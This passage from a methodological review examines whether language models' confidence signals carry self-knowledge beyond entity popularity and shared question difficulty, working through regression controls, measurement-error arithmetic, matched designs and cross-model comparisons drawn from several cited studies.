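| Attention probe | 0.81 | 47% | 95% |
| Attention and answer probability | 0.82 | 46% | 96% |

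Popularity alone reaches 0.74, so it accounts for much of what the other predictors achieve. But Yuksekgonul and colleagues only compared it with those predictors. Their combined predictor used attention and answer probability but not sitelinks, so the table doesn't show how much either would add to popularity.

The difference between 0.82 and 0.74 can't settle that, because answer probability might score higher only by reflecting the model's exposure to a player more accurately than sitelinks do. A signal that scored lower than popularity could still reflect self-knowledge, since it can be weak across the whole set but informative among equally popular entities. Attention in particular could score well largely because it reflects fame. A regression on the attention weights alone predicted the players' sitelink counts with a rank correlation of at least 0.65 in all three Llama 2 models, though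 it left out players with fewer than 15 sitelinks.

### A familiarity score tested against page views

Brzezinka ran a more direct test on the Polish dataset. He read a familiarity score from the model's activations at the end of the question, before it began answering, and tested whether the score predicted that most of the model's five answers about an entity would be wrong. The score still helped to predict these errors after controlling for the logarithm of page views and for domain (likelihood-ratio test, p = 0.013 for Bielik-11B and p < 0.001 for Qwen3-14B).

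The paper is inconsistent about this result. One sentence leaves open whether familiarity predicts correctness beyond page views and domain, and refers to the limitations section. But that section reports the test and both p-values, as does the end of the sentence's own paragraph. The sentence is probably left over from an earlier draft.

Even so, the evidence is limited. Qwen3-14B gave mostly correct answers for only seven of the 240 real entities, too few for the large-sample approximation behind its p-value to be reliable. Grading one or two answers differently could change the p-value considerably. PLLuM-12B had 25 such entities, but Brzezinka reports the test only for Qwen3-14B and Bielik. If he tested all four models, correcting for that by multiplying each p-value by four would raise Bielik's to 0.052. He also gives no coefficients and no held-out comparison of the regressions, so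 the size of the improvement is unknown.

Brzezinka also compared familiarity with popularity as gates. A gate is a rule for choosing which questions a model should answer and which it should decline or leave to a search. A gate's score is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better. To calculate it, the researcher ranks the questions from safest to riskiest, finds the error rate among the safest one, the safest two and so on up to the whole set, and averages these rates.

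Brzezinka's figures for Bielik-11B show a gate based only on popularity, measured by page views, outperforming the familiarity gate, although he reports the opposite. The AURCs he gives are 0.606 for popularity and 0.662 for familiarity, and lower is better, as his own table of gates states. He could have swapped the two figures, but the table makes that unlikely. It gives the familiarity gate an AURC of 0.701 on 320 entities, with error rates that match counting all 80 invented names as errors. Without those names, which the probe mostly ranks last, the AURC would be about 0.66, so 0.662 is almost certainly the familiarity gate's score on the 240 real entities.

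Bielik was mostly right about 51 of those 240. A gate that ranked them at random would have an AURC of about 0.79, and a perfect one about 0.46. Ranking by page views closes roughly 55% of that gap, and ranking by familiarity closes 38%. The difference could be partly due to chance, and Brzezinka gives no interval for it.

This is consistent with the likelihood-ratio test, because page views can be the better predictor when each measure is used alone, while familiarity still adds information beyond page views. A gate that used both would have shown how much familiarity adds, but Brzezinka does not report one.

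His table of gates has no popularity-only row, so the comparison with page views is missing for the other models. These are its results for the three models that never refused:

| Gate | Bielik-11B | Qwen3-14B | PLLuM-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity probe, before answering | 0.701 | 0.923 | 0.852 |
| Semantic entropy, after five answers | 0.697 | 0.944 | 0.811 |
| No gate | 0.841 | 0.978 | 0.922 |

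The familiarity probe performs nearly as well as semantic entropy with a fraction of the compute. But a quarter of the entities are invented, and the probe is best at recognising these. On real entities alone, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers better than the probe for Bielik (AUROC 0.805 against 0.764) and PLLuM (0.782 against 0.722). The probe did better for Qwen3 (0.914 against 0.806), but again with only seven entities on one side of the comparison.

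### Popularity added to confidence

Many studies test whether adding popularity improves a prediction of correctness based on confidence. An improvement shows that confidence doesn't capture everything popularity indicates about correctness, which can be true of a model with excellent self-knowledge or with none. Self-knowledge beyond popularity requires the reverse result, that adding confidence improves a prediction based on popularity.

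Two variables can differ greatly in how much each improves a regression that already contains the other. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compares regressions that predict a model's behaviour in 11,000 trials with short factual questions, using the AIC, a score that rewards fit and penalises extra variables. Adding confidence to a regression that already contained question difficulty improved the AIC by 1,443. Adding difficulty to one that already contained confidence improved it by only 3, though this was still statistically significant (p = 0.025).

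Ni and colleagues studied popularity and confidence in six older models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5. They asked the models for the directors of 10,964 films, the performers of 2,157 songs and the birthplaces of 13,309 basketball players, and measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens. They used sitelinks to measure the popularity of the entity in the question and of the model's answer, and counted the Wikipedia documents that mention both.

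They first calculated partial correlations, which measure how two variables are related when others are held fixed. They converted the values to ranks and used linear regression to predict both confidence and one popularity measure from the other two measures. They then correlated the two sets of prediction errors. They did this separately for right and wrong answers, which also held correctness fixed. The table gives the range across models.

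| Questions | Answers | Popularity of the question's entity | Popularity of the given answer | Co-occurrence of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Right | 0.08 to 0.17 | 0.05 to 0.16 | 0.11 to 0.29 |
| Films | Wrong | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.11 to 0.31 | 0.18 to 0.50 |
| Songs | Right | 0.00 to 0.16 | 0.00 to 0.31 | 0.01 to 0.18 |
| Songs | Wrong | −0.01 to 0.11 | −0.01 to 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.66 |
| Basketball | Right | 0.02 to 0.24 | −0.18 to −0.01 | −0.05 to 0.18 |
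| Basketball | Wrong | 0.16 to 0.17 | −0.10 to 0.10 | −0.10 to 0.04 |

The basketball rows cover only three models, because the Qwen2.5 models answered fewer than 8% of those questions correctly.

Confidence therefore follows popularity even among answers that are all wrong. For films and songs, it mostly follows how often the given answer appears together with the subject, and this is as true of the larger Qwen2.5 models as of the smallest. The subject's own popularity matters much less for these two categories once the other two measures are held fixed, so controlling only for the subject's page views could leave the effect of appearing together in place. For basketball players the pattern reverses, perhaps because few documents mention both a player and his birthplace.

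The correlations are often weaker among right answers. Ni and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of popularity and confidence values, since right answers tend to involve popular entities and have high confidence. So the weaker correlations don't mean that popularity has no effect on confidence when the model is right.

Co-occurrence was also the popularity measure that raised the AUROC of their neural network from 0.840, with confidence alone, to 0.877. The held-out half of the data used for this test had similar numbers of right and wrong answers. With right and wrong answers in their natural proportions, the improvement was similar (0.835 to 0.876). The improvement was smaller when they applied a network to a different model (0.830 to 0.861) or a different set of questions (0.828 to 0.845).

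Popularity improved calibration much less. Refitting confidence alone reduced the average calibration error from 0.356 to 0.052, and adding co-occurrence reduced it only to 0.050. A standard recalibration without any popularity data also lowered average confidence in wrong answers from 0.765 to 0.305. With all three popularity measures it fell to 0.254, and Ni and colleagues stress this full drop from 0.765.

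Their results also allow a rough check of the converse. They report how often each predictor correctly classified answers as right or wrong, using the cut-off that worked best on the training data.

| Predictor | Films | Songs | Basketball | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity of the question's entity | 70.3% | 68.3% | 55.0% | 64.5% |
| Confidence | 81.9% | 80.7% | 68.7% | 77.1% |
| Both | 83.2% | 81.8% | 68.7% | 77.9% |
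| Co-occurrence | 87.6% | 87.3% | 62.0% | 79.0% |
| Confidence and co-occurrence | 89.5% | 88.4% | 69.9% | 82.6% |

Adding confidence to the popularity of the question's entity raises the average by 13 points, while adding popularity to confidence raises it by less than one point. Each question set has a single question type, so differences between types can't explain this. The comparison slightly favors the combined predictors, because they are neural networks and popularity alone had only a cut-off. That probably accounts for little of the 13-point gain, and the result suggests that confidence contains a good deal of information that the subject's sitelinks do not.

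Once co-occurrence is known, confidence adds only one or two points for films and songs. But the co-occurrence of the subject and the given answer also partly indicates whether the answer is true, as a search of Wikipedia would, so the small gain does not show that confidence contains little beyond popularity. A film's Wikipedia article names its director and rarely names the wrong one. In the film questions, the typical wrong answer from Llama 3 8B appeared with the film in no documents, and the typical right answer appeared with it in 11.

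### Why a noisy measure controls too little

Even a perfect regression controls only for measured popularity. If that measure tracks exposure poorly, a signal that reflects only exposure will still predict the outcome after the adjustment.

Suppose that a model's confidence equals its exposure to the entity, that exposure correlates 0.6 with correctness, and that page views correlate 0.7 with exposure. If the errors in page views are random, so that page views are related to correctness only through exposure, then page views correlate 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 with correctness.

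To find the partial correlation, we scale all the variables to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, subtract the parts of confidence and correctness that page views predict, and correlate what remains.

- Page views predict 0.7 × views for confidence. What remains has a variance of 1 − 0.7² = 0.51.
- They predict 0.42 × views for correctness. What remains has a variance of 1 − 0.42² = 0.8236.
- The covariance of the two remainders is 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.42 = 0.306.

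Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives the partial correlation:

0.306 / √(0.51 × 0.8236) = 0.47

The control has reduced the correlation only from 0.60 to 0.47, although nothing would remain if exposure itself were fixed. In general, if page views correlate q with exposure and exposure correlates y with correctness, the partial correlation is:

y × √[(1 − q²) / (1 − q²y²)]

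| Correlation of the measure with exposure | Partial correlation when y = 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 0.70 | 0.47 |
| 0.90 | 0.31 |
| 0.95 | 0.23 |
| 1.00 | 0 |

The value of 0.7 is not pessimistic. Abdallah and colleagues found a similar average rank correlation between page views and a model's own probability for a name, although that probability is not a count of exposure. Mozafari and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.41 between page views and mentions among the most mentioned entities in OLMo 3's training text.

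More data, narrower levels or a more flexible curve would not help, because none of these makes page views a better measure of exposure. Controlling for a second measure as well helps somewhat. If both measures correlate 0.7 with exposure and their errors are unrelated, the partial correlation falls from 0.47 to 0.40. The benefit is smaller if the measures share errors, as two Wikipedia statistics may.

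A researcher can also calculate how good the popularity measure would have to be for the result to mean more than exposure. If its errors are random, exposure could explain the whole relation between confidence and correctness unless the measure's correlation with exposure is higher than:

√(r_CP × r_PY / r_CY)

Here r_CP is the correlation between confidence and popularity, r_PY is the correlation between popularity and correctness, and r_CY is the correlation between confidence and correctness. In the example, the formula gives √(0.7 × 0.42 / 0.6) = 0.7, which equals the quality of the measure, so exposure can explain the entire correlation between confidence and correctness.

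The formula shows roughly how far Brzezinka's result for Bielik-11B can be trusted. The familiarity score had a rank correlation of 0.57 with page views, and page views predicted correctness about as well as the score did, or better. If the two predicted it equally well (r_PY = r_CY), the threshold is √0.57, or about 0.75. Polish page views would have to correlate with Bielik's exposure more strongly than that to rule out the possibility that the familiarity score merely measures exposure more accurately than page views do. Brzezinka calls page views an imperfect substitute for exposure, partly because his 12 months of views are more recent than the models' training data.

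For Qwen3-14B, the familiarity score had a rank correlation of 0.11 with page views, so the same assumption gives a threshold of about 0.33. That threshold is much easier to reach. However, Polish page views may also be less informative about a model that was not trained mainly on Polish, and the result still depends on seven entities.

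## Matching on difficulty

Two questions about equally popular entities can differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose the pages about two villages each draw 40 readers a month, and a model is asked to name each village's mayor. One mayor has held office for thirty years and appears in hundreds of regional news reports, while the other took over last spring. Almost any model will do better on the first question. A confidence signal could therefore rank the two correctly using features of the questions, without any information about what this particular model has learned.

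Besides popularity, difficulty depends on how easy the answer is to guess, how clear the wording is, and how often texts state the fact. Regression can adjust only for the causes that a researcher has measured. Matching compares answers that are already alike, so a close match also removes the effects of unmeasured causes.

### Measuring difficulty with other models

Researchers can measure a question's difficulty by the share of other models that get it wrong. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, did this with eight open models, mostly on competition mathematics. For each model, they calculated difficulty from the other seven, so its own mistakes did not count.

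Measured difficulty depends on which models are used. When Bao and colleagues split the eight models into two groups of four, the groups' difficulty rankings correlated at 0.85 on one set of mathematics problems but only 0.52 on another. The correlations with difficulty labels derived from human performance were 0.54 and 0.35. Matching on a few models' results therefore leaves some differences in difficulty, just as matching on page views leaves some differences in exposure.

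The study also shows why difficulty matters. Bao and colleagues looked only at problems that the tested model had solved, so its own success was the same throughout. Its confidence still followed the other models' error rates:

| Signal of low confidence | Correlation with difficulty, HARP | Correlation with difficulty, E2H-AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among answers to seven rewordings | 0.42 | 0.55 |
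| Semantic entropy | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Average uncertainty about the next token | 0.15 | 0.13 |

These signals therefore partly measure how hard a problem is for models in general. The problems have no popularity labels, and mathematics differs from recalling facts, so the figures may not apply to questions about villages. They do show that a confidence signal can contain a large component shared across models.

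### Pairing answers about similar entities

The simplest matched design pairs a right answer with a wrong one of the same question type and nearly the same popularity, then counts how often the right answer has the higher confidence.

1. Sort the answers by question type, such as birthplace or mayor.
2. Set the largest popularity difference to allow within a pair. A limit of 0.1 on the base-10 logarithm lets page views differ by about 26%.
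3. Match each right answer with the closest unused wrong answer of the same type, and drop those without a partner.
4. Check that the right answer's entity is the more popular one in about half of the pairs.
5. Count the pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half.

If the right answer ranks higher in 232 of 400 pairs, the score is 0.58, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 0.63. The score has the same meaning as a within-level AUROC, but no pair spans the whole width of a popularity level. If several pairs concern the same entity, the researcher should compute the interval by bootstrapping over entities.

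Matching this way loses some data. At the lowest popularity levels, where right answers are rare, most wrong answers will have no right answer to match. The researcher should report how many answers remain and how popular their entities are, because the result applies only to those answers.

This design doesn't solve the problem of the two mayors, whose villages match in type and popularity. The researcher can also match on other models' error rate, or hold the entity or the question fixed.

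### Asking several questions about one entity

Suppose a researcher asks a model where a writer was born, which school she attended, who her first publisher was and where she died. If the model answers two correctly and two incorrectly, the answers form four pairs about the same person, each with one correct and one incorrect answer.

Any signal based only on the writer's name has the same value for all four questions. This applies to her page views, her number of mentions in the training text and the probability the model assigns to her name. Every pair is then a tie, so such a signal must score 0.5. A confidence signal that scores higher must depend on something other than the name.

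If a probe reads the activations at the name, the questions should begin with the name, as in "Colette: place of birth?". In a typical language model, a token's activations depend only on that token and the text before it. If different words come before the name, its activations can differ between questions and reveal what the question is about.

Differences between question types remain, but comparing two writers with opposite results removes them:

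| | Birthplace | School |
|---|---|---|
| Writer X | Right, confidence 0.8 | Wrong, confidence 0.5 |
| Writer Y | Wrong, confidence 0.6 | Right, confidence 0.4 |

The confidence values add up to 1.2 for the right answers and 1.1 for the wrong ones, so this group of four counts in favour of self-knowledge. Each sum contains one answer about each writer and one of each type, so if the model is always 0.2 more confident about X, or about birthplaces, both sums rise by the same amount. The researcher repeats this comparison for many such groups and counts how often the right answers have the higher sum.

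To carry out the design, the researcher should:

1. Choose question types that apply to every entity and have one correct answer each.
2. Ask every question about every entity in a separate conversation, so that one answer cannot affect the next.
3. Keep the entities for which the model gave at least one right and one wrong answer.
4. Form all the groups of four with opposite results, and bootstrap by entity.

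Such a study needs many entities, because the model will often recall nothing about an obscure writer and nearly everything about a famous one. The design also doesn't control for differences in co-occurrence, since texts may mention a writer with her birthplace far more often than with her school.

### Giving one question to two models

A researcher can ask two models the same questions and check whether the model that is more confident on a given question is more often right. Each comparison holds the question's popularity, wording, type and ease of guessing exactly constant, so only the models differ.

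1. Ask both models the same questions with the same prompts.
2. Put their confidence on a common scale. One model may state 90% where another states 60% for no particular reason, so it is safer to compare each answer's rank among that model's own answers.
3. Keep the questions on which exactly one model is right and their confidence differs.
4. Count how often the more confident model is the right one, separately for the questions where each model is the more confident.

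Here is an invented example with 1,000 questions. Models A and B say only "yes" or "no" when asked whether they can answer.

| | Only A is right | Both right or both wrong | Only B is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A says yes | 15 | 75 | 10 |
| Both say yes or both say no | 75 | 650 | 75 |
| Only B says yes | 10 | 75 | 15 |

The models differ in both confidence and result on just 50 questions. The more confident model is right on 30 of these, or 60%. The 95% interval runs from about 46% to 74%, so even 1,000 questions would be too few to show whether these two models have any self-knowledge.

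The count can mislead when one model is much better than the other:

| | Only A is right | Only B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Only A says yes | 64 | 16 |
| Only B says yes | 16 | 4 |

Here the more confident model is right on 68 of 100 questions. However, A is right 80% of the time whether or not it is the more confident model, so confidence gives no information about correctness. The figure is 68% only because A is both more accurate and more willing to say yes. Showing the two rows separately makes this clear, as does comparing only models of similar accuracy.

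The design does not equalise exposure. If A's training text contained more French regional news than B's, A could be right more often about French villages, and their names could also be more familiar to it. A's higher confidence would then help predict its own performance, but could still come from the familiarity heuristic.

### One person against the group

Someone who feels sure she could recognise the capital of Finland may be judging only that most people could. Nelson, Leonesio, Landwehr and Narens (1986) compared how well a person's own feeling of knowing, group norms and item difficulty each predicted that person's memory performance.

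For language models, the tested model's confidence corresponds to the person's own feeling, other models' average confidence to the group norm, and other models' error rate to item difficulty. If a model's own confidence added no predictive power to the other two, the test would have found nothing specific to that model.

As with popularity, the clearer test is whether a person's own judgment improves a prediction that already uses the group's judgment. Comparing the predictors one at a time is not enough, because an average over many people or models cancels individual noise. The average can therefore be the better predictor even when each individual has some private information.

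### Twenty models on six benchmarks

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, applied the two-model comparison to 20 models from seven developers, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Individuated metacognition is their term for a model's ability to judge its own chances of answering a particular question correctly, in a way specific to that model and without first trying to answer.

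The test most relevant to popularity used 1,000 questions from SQuAD, which asks about Wikipedia passages. Moran and Whiting removed the passages so that the models had to answer from memory. The other benchmarks covered academic subjects (MMLU-Pro), contracts (LegalBench), competition mathematics (MATH and Omni-MATH) and scientific programming (SciCode). Before answering, each model gave a short explanation and then said, yes or no, whether it could answer correctly without further help. On every benchmark except LegalBench, the researchers also asked models that had succeeded with help whether they could have succeeded without it.

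They first examined how similar the models' replies were. Two models can rank questions by difficulty in the same order and still give different replies, because one answers yes more readily. Tetrachoric correlation accounts for this by assuming that each reply comes from a continuous, normally distributed judgment, and that the reply is yes when the judgment exceeds that model's threshold. It then estimates the correlation between the underlying judgments. Factor analysis of these correlations shows how much of the variation the models share.

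The table gives the results for judgments made before answering. Its last two columns compare the main factor in the models' confidence with the main factor in their actual results. Contested questions are those where 10–90% of models said yes and 10–90% were right.

| Benchmark | Questions | Share of first confidence factor | Share of second | Correlation with results, all questions | Contested questions |
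|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 1,000 | 55% | 29% | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 48% | 17% | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| LegalBench | 1,000 | 36% | 31% | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| MATH | 500 | 25% | 12% | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Omni-MATH | 1,000 | 36% | 21% | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| SciCode | 421 | 37% | 18% | 0.28 | 0.15 |

On SQuAD, one shared scale accounts for over half of the variation in confidence. Moran and Whiting consider much of the second factor an artefact of the unreliable correlations from models that say yes or no to nearly everything. The case for a single scale is weaker on LegalBench, where the first two factors are almost the same size. Moran and Whiting treat the factor results for mathematics and programming as exploratory because those data did not fit the method's assumptions.

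The correlations are lower on contested questions, possibly because models share a poor sense of difficulty that works only for very easy and very hard questions. But removing those questions also narrows the range of both scores, which by itself lowers a correlation. The paper counts 1,015 contested SQuAD questions but lists only 1,000 questions for the whole benchmark, so at least one of these counts is wrong.

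#### Comparing every pair of models

For each pair of models, the researchers then calculated the difference in confidence and the difference in performance on every question. Each difference can be −1, 0 or 1. They correlated the two using Kendall's tau-b, which measures how consistently, across pairs of questions, the one with the larger confidence difference also has the larger performance difference. A value of 0 means no relation, and the formula partly corrects for ties.

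The average tau-b was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH. Ties keep these values small. In the invented example with 1,000 questions, tau-b is only 0.048, even though the more confident model is right in 60% of the decisive cases. The average should therefore be compared with the value expected by chance.

Moran and Whiting used two null distributions, meaning sets of results from shuffled data. Both are easier to follow from the covariance between the two differences. If c is a model's confidence and r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then:

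cov(c_A − c_B, r_A − r_B) = [cov(c_A, r_A) + cov(c_B, r_B)] − [cov(c_A, r_B) + cov(c_B, r_A)]

The first bracket measures how well each model's confidence predicts its own results. The second measures how well it predicts the other model's.

- One null shuffles all four sets of values separately, so every term is about zero. The observed averages were slightly higher than this, and more pairs of models were statistically significant than chance would explain.
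- The other keeps each model's confidence and results together but shuffles the questions separately for each model. This preserves the first bracket and removes the second. Except on MATH, the observed averages were well below this null, so confidence predicted the other model's results to a considerable extent.

The above-chance results that remained could still have come from differences in ability, as in the example where A is right 80% of the time. The researchers compared only models of similar accuracy, using questions that 25% to 75% of models got right and 25% to 75% said they could answer. The average tau-b fell to about zero on every benchmark except MATH. The 20 models form at most 190 pairs, and the restriction to similar accuracy leaves fewer, so the test could miss a small effect. But the result is what we would expect if confidence reflected only difficulty shared by all the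 models.

On MATH, the relation held among equally accurate models. It was concentrated in pairs where only one model was trained for step-by-step reasoning (median tau-b 0.129), and pairs of two reasoning models showed no significant relation. The reasoning models had often solved the problem while explaining whether they could. Moran and Whiting don't count this as individuated metacognition because the model has already used the ability it is judging, but it would count under the broader definition of self-knowledge, which includes judging an answer already given.

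#### A model's confidence against the consensus

In another test, the researchers asked one or two models per benchmark for the same judgment 20 times and used the share of yes replies as the model's confidence. They compared this with the average of all the models' single replies. They also trained two simple classifiers to predict whether the model would be right. One used only surface features of the question, such as its length, and the other also used features of the model's explanation, such as hedging words. The scores are AUROCs.

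| Benchmark and model | Own confidence | Consensus | Question text | Question and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.536 | 0.657 |
| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.502 | 0.683 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.635 | 0.706 |
| LegalBench, Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.662 | 0.788 |
| MATH, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.634 | 0.703 |
| Omni-MATH, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.564 | 0.619 |
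| SciCode, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.543 | 0.539 |

The consensus predicted a model's results better than the model's own confidence in six of the seven cases. The small gap for GPT-4o on SQuAD could be due to chance, but the gap for Claude 3 Haiku is too large for that. The consensus includes the tested model's own reply, which should make little difference among so many replies. These scores don't show whether adding a model's own confidence would improve a prediction based on the consensus.

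The explanations sometimes contained more information than the verdicts. On LegalBench, Gemini's own confidence was slightly worse than chance, while the classifier that also saw its explanation reached 0.788. The classifier had learned from graded answers, an advantage Gemini lacked when it gave its verdict.

#### What the test leaves out

A single yes or no hides most differences in confidence. A model may say yes both to a question it will almost certainly get right and to one where it only barely leans toward yes. Moran and Whiting chose this format partly because different models use percentages differently, and they acknowledge that it loses information. Their main results therefore concern one kind of stated confidence, given before answering. Answer probabilities, probes and agreement among repeated answers could behave differently. Several of the 20 models were also old by 2026.

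The questions have no popularity labels either, so the study can't show how much of the shared scale reflects popularity. SQuAD questions can be ambiguous without their passages, and the models may just agree on which ones lack necessary information. Page views for each question's subject would show whether the models say yes mainly to questions about popular subjects.

### What models claim to know best

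Li and Shi compared models' claims with general fame by asking GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about pairs of entities. Each model had to say which entity it knew more about, or that it knew both equally well or neither. The 3,350 different pairs came from 400 real entities and 30 invented ones. The researchers turned each model's choices into a ranking with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each entity a strength so that the stronger of two is more likely to be chosen.

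They compared the rankings with NameRank, the share of their 36 models that recognise an entity, and with each model's own earlier answers.

| Model | Correlation with recognition by all 36 models | Correlation with own record, among entities it knew |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.53 | −0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.57 | −0.09 |

The three models' rankings also correlated with one another at about 0.90. Li and Shi conclude that the models report general fame rather than their own knowledge.

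The correlations near zero are weak evidence for this. A model's record on each entity was a score for how much of a reference text its single answer covered. A long, detailed reference is harder to cover, so a model can score lower on an entity it knows better. Li and Shi warn that these scores do not measure depth of knowledge across entities.

Pairs in which the model had earlier recognised one entity but not the other are more informative. In some of these pairs, more of the 36 models recognised the entity that the tested model did not know. A model that answered only by fame would choose that entity, but the three models chose it in only 0% to 9% of cases. GPT-5.5 chose the entity it knew in 65% of cases, and the other two did so in 36%. In the remaining cases, the models mostly abstained.

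This comparison suggests that the models had some information about themselves that general fame does not provide. But it includes only 109 pairs across the three models, with just 14 for one of them, and each label is based on a single answer. The information may also be just the model's familiarity with a name, because the question was which entity it knew, not whether it knew a particular fact.

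When comparing an invented entity with one they knew, the models chose the invented one, or called the two equally well known, in only one of 684 pairs.

### The same question with more famous wrong answers

Multiple-choice questions offer another way to hold a question fixed. Abdallah and colleagues changed only the wrong options. In one version, they chose these at random from a list of candidates. In another, which they call the popular trap, they used the three most popular candidates and required all of them to be more popular than the correct answer.

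In one study, models were 45% accurate when they chose an option of low popularity and 3% accurate when they chose a very popular one. Their average confidence stayed between 54% and 59% whatever the option's popularity.

The groups depend on the popularity of the option the model chose, so the drop to 3% does not mean that popular wrong options lowered the models' accuracy by 42 points. In the popular trap, every wrong option is more popular than the correct one, so a model that guessed at random would also be wrong whenever it chose one of the three most popular options. On MuSiQue, one of the four sources of questions, only 4% of correct answers have a popularity score in the top range, so a very popular choice there is usually wrong, whatever the reason for choosing it.

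Two other figures that Abdallah and colleagues report follow largely from the design. In the popular trap, 99.8% of errors were choices of a more popular option, but the rules make any other kind of error impossible. The correlation between being right and the popularity of the chosen option was −0.89, but random guessing would also give a strongly negative correlation.

Comparing the two versions directly shows much smaller changes in accuracy. The table gives accuracy on MuSiQue and the share of answers to which the model assigned a probability above 95%.

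| Model | Accuracy, random options | Accuracy, popular trap | Near-certain answers, random options | Near-certain answers, popular trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 6.2% | 10.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% | 9.3% | 14.1% |

None of these four models became noticeably less accurate. Abdallah and colleagues explain that some famous options fit the question badly and are easy to rule out. Accuracy did fall for three stronger models, from 70.1% to 64.5% for o1-mini, from 65.1% to 58.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 62.8% to 55.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 874 questions per version, drops of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. But the options differ in more than popularity, so popularity may not be the only cause.

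The rise in near-certain answers is better evidence about confidence than the popularity groups are. For Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, accuracy barely changed as near-certain answers became more common, so more popular options seem to have made these models more certain but not more accurate.

The errors also suggest a bias towards popular options. DeepSeek-V2-Lite was wrong on 68.9% of questions in the popular trap, and it chose one of the two most popular options in 66.0% of all cases. If its errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, the second figure would have been about 46%. The imbalance is so large that tied popularity scores might account for some of it.

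Further evidence that the models knew the answers is less convincing. About 29% of the errors in the popular trap were on questions the same model answered correctly when the wrong options were less popular than the right one, but random guessing among four options would give 25%. Gemma 2 9B did no better in the popular trap on questions it had answered correctly without options (33.5%) than on all questions (33.6%), so the multiple-choice format may have caused some of its errors.

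None of these results shows whether confidence separates right from wrong answers at a given popularity. Average confidence can stay level across the groups while the right answers within each have higher confidence than the wrong ones. The different versions of a question could help test this, since we can check whether a model is more confident in the version it gets right.

### Overmatching

Overmatching means matching so closely that the control holds fixed part of the ability under study and so removes that ability from the comparison. Matching on other models' success risks this because models trained on similar text learn many of the same facts.

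Suppose a model answers 3,000 questions about equally popular villages. It learned a third of the facts well and has a 90% chance of answering each of those questions correctly. Its chance is 50% on another third and 10% on the rest. Its confidence equals these chances exactly and comes from how well it has stored each fact. This confidence predicts which answers are correct with an AUROC of 0.856, and popularity cannot explain any of that.

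Now suppose other models learned the same facts equally well. If the researcher groups the questions by those models' success rate, the groups are the same three thirds. The model has the same confidence in every answer within a group, so its AUROC within each group falls to 0.5. These are the same figures the fame-only model produced before and after controlling for popularity, but this model's confidence came from its own stored facts.

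Comparing two models has the same weakness. If both know the same 40 mayors out of 100 and each says yes to exactly those 40, both have perfect self-knowledge. But the comparison uses only cases where the models disagree, and here there are none.

The second null in Moran and Whiting's study is affected too. Suppose that two equally accurate models each base their confidence only on whether they know the fact, and that their right answers correlate at 0.6. Each model's confidence will then predict the other's results 0.6 times as well as its own, measured by covariance. The covariance of the differences falls to 40% of its value under the null, even though neither model uses information about general difficulty. Models with genuine self-knowledge should therefore be expected to produce results below that null. The fact that the relation disappears among equally accurate models is stronger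 evidence against self-knowledge, since self-knowledge of this kind would remain visible wherever the two models knew different facts. But the relation could still disappear if the models had learned each fact about equally well.

Pareto AI's *LLM Metacognition*, the same team's earlier account of the SQuAD experiment with 19 models, states that "Genuine self-knowledge would be model-specific." That is too strong. Two students who learned the same chapters of a textbook may each know exactly which chapters they learned. Their judgments would be nearly identical, but each would still be based on that student's own memory.

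Pareto AI also describes an experiment that supports a shared scale. The team found a direction in the activations of Mistral-7B, a model outside the original set, that separated its yes replies from its no replies. They shifted the activations along this direction by different amounts to imitate each of the 19 models' replies, with roughly 80% agreement. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since two unrelated models that each say yes 80% of the time agree on 68% of questions. Even perfect agreement would not show whether the shared scale reflects fame or facts that all the models had learned.

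Matching on other models' success is therefore most useful when a signal remains afterward. That signal contains information specific to the tested model, though possibly only about that model's own exposure to the entity. If the signal disappears, the models may represent fame or difficulty similarly, or they may have the same knowledge. Comparisons with probes on other models' internal states leave the same ambiguity.

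Choosing reference models trained on different text, for example mainly on Polish or mainly on English, can reduce the problem because there will be more facts that only one of them has learned. If the training text is public, the researcher can select questions whose facts appear in only one model's text. The main result should come from matching on popularity and question type, with the match on other models' success reported beside it as a stricter test.

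## Comparing with predictors outside the model

Suppose a program predicts whether a language model will answer each question correctly, using only the question's text and a list of the model's past results. If it predicts as well as a probe on the model's activations, the probe's score doesn't show that the activations contain any information beyond what the question reveals. The program can also learn from topic, question type and wording, including features the researcher never thought to measure.

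An outside predictor can use the question or another model, but not the tested model's own states. The popularity-only baseline is the simplest example.

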